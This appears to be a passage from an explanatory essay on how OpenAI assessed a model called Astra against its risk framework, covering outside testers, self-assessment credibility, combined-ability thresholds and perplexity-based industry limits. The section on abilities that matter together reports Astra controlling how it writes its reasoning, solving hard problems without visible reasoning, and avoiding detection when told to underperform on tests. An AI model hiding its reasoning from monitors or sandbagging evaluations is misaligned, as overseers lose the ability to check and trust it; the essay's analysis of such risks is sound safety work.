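Outside testers provide some protection by supplying evidence, but OpenAI made the decisions. Besides Irregular, they included the nonprofit SecureBio, which tested Astra's knowledge of biology. OpenAI published Irregular's finding about hardened targets even though it weakened the case for the Critical label.

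A company's verdict on its own model is also easier to trust when it goes against the company's interests. Declaring AGI brings publicity, whereas declaring a model dangerous brings delays and costs. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitored. Its finding that Astra was Critical is therefore fairly credible, although a reputation for powerful hacking tools may also attract customers. The findings that Astra was not High in AI research and that Claude had not doubled the pace of progress deserve more outside checking, because they spared the companies extra obligations.

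### Abilities that matter together

Separate thresholds can miss a danger that comes from several abilities at once. Astra became better at hacking and, in some ways, better at hiding its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing anything down, which would leave less reasoning for a monitor to check. The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring but did not test whether it would. OpenAI found that Astra could avoid detection when researchers told it to underperform on tests on purpose. OpenAI also found that, overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

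OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical level for hiding. It lists undermining safeguards and deliberate underperformance as research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. These categories still have some effect once a model is High or Critical in a tracked area such as cybersecurity, because OpenAI must then report on its safeguards against misalignment, and those safeguards must hold up against any ability to undermine them. The combination did receive attention for Astra.

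Thresholds for single capabilities can miss a model that falls just short of each one but is dangerous overall, such as one that is fairly good at hacking, deception and working alone for weeks. Companies could write thresholds for combinations, as Google DeepMind did when it put situational awareness and evasion of oversight into one level. But the seven abilities that Bengio and colleagues list form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, so writing and testing a threshold for each would be impractical.

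A review that isn't tied to any particular ability would cover more of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that every model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. Reviewers consider whether the protections are together sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. This approach is better suited to combinations of abilities, but it relies even more on the company's judgment.

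OpenAI has proposed safety thresholds for the whole industry, based partly on perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. A general score makes more sense here than as a definition of AGI, because it would only determine when a developer has to produce evidence of safety.

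Perplexity may be a poor choice of score, though. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model trained to reason for longer might therefore become much better at hacking and deception without triggering a review. The values OpenAI has published also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.
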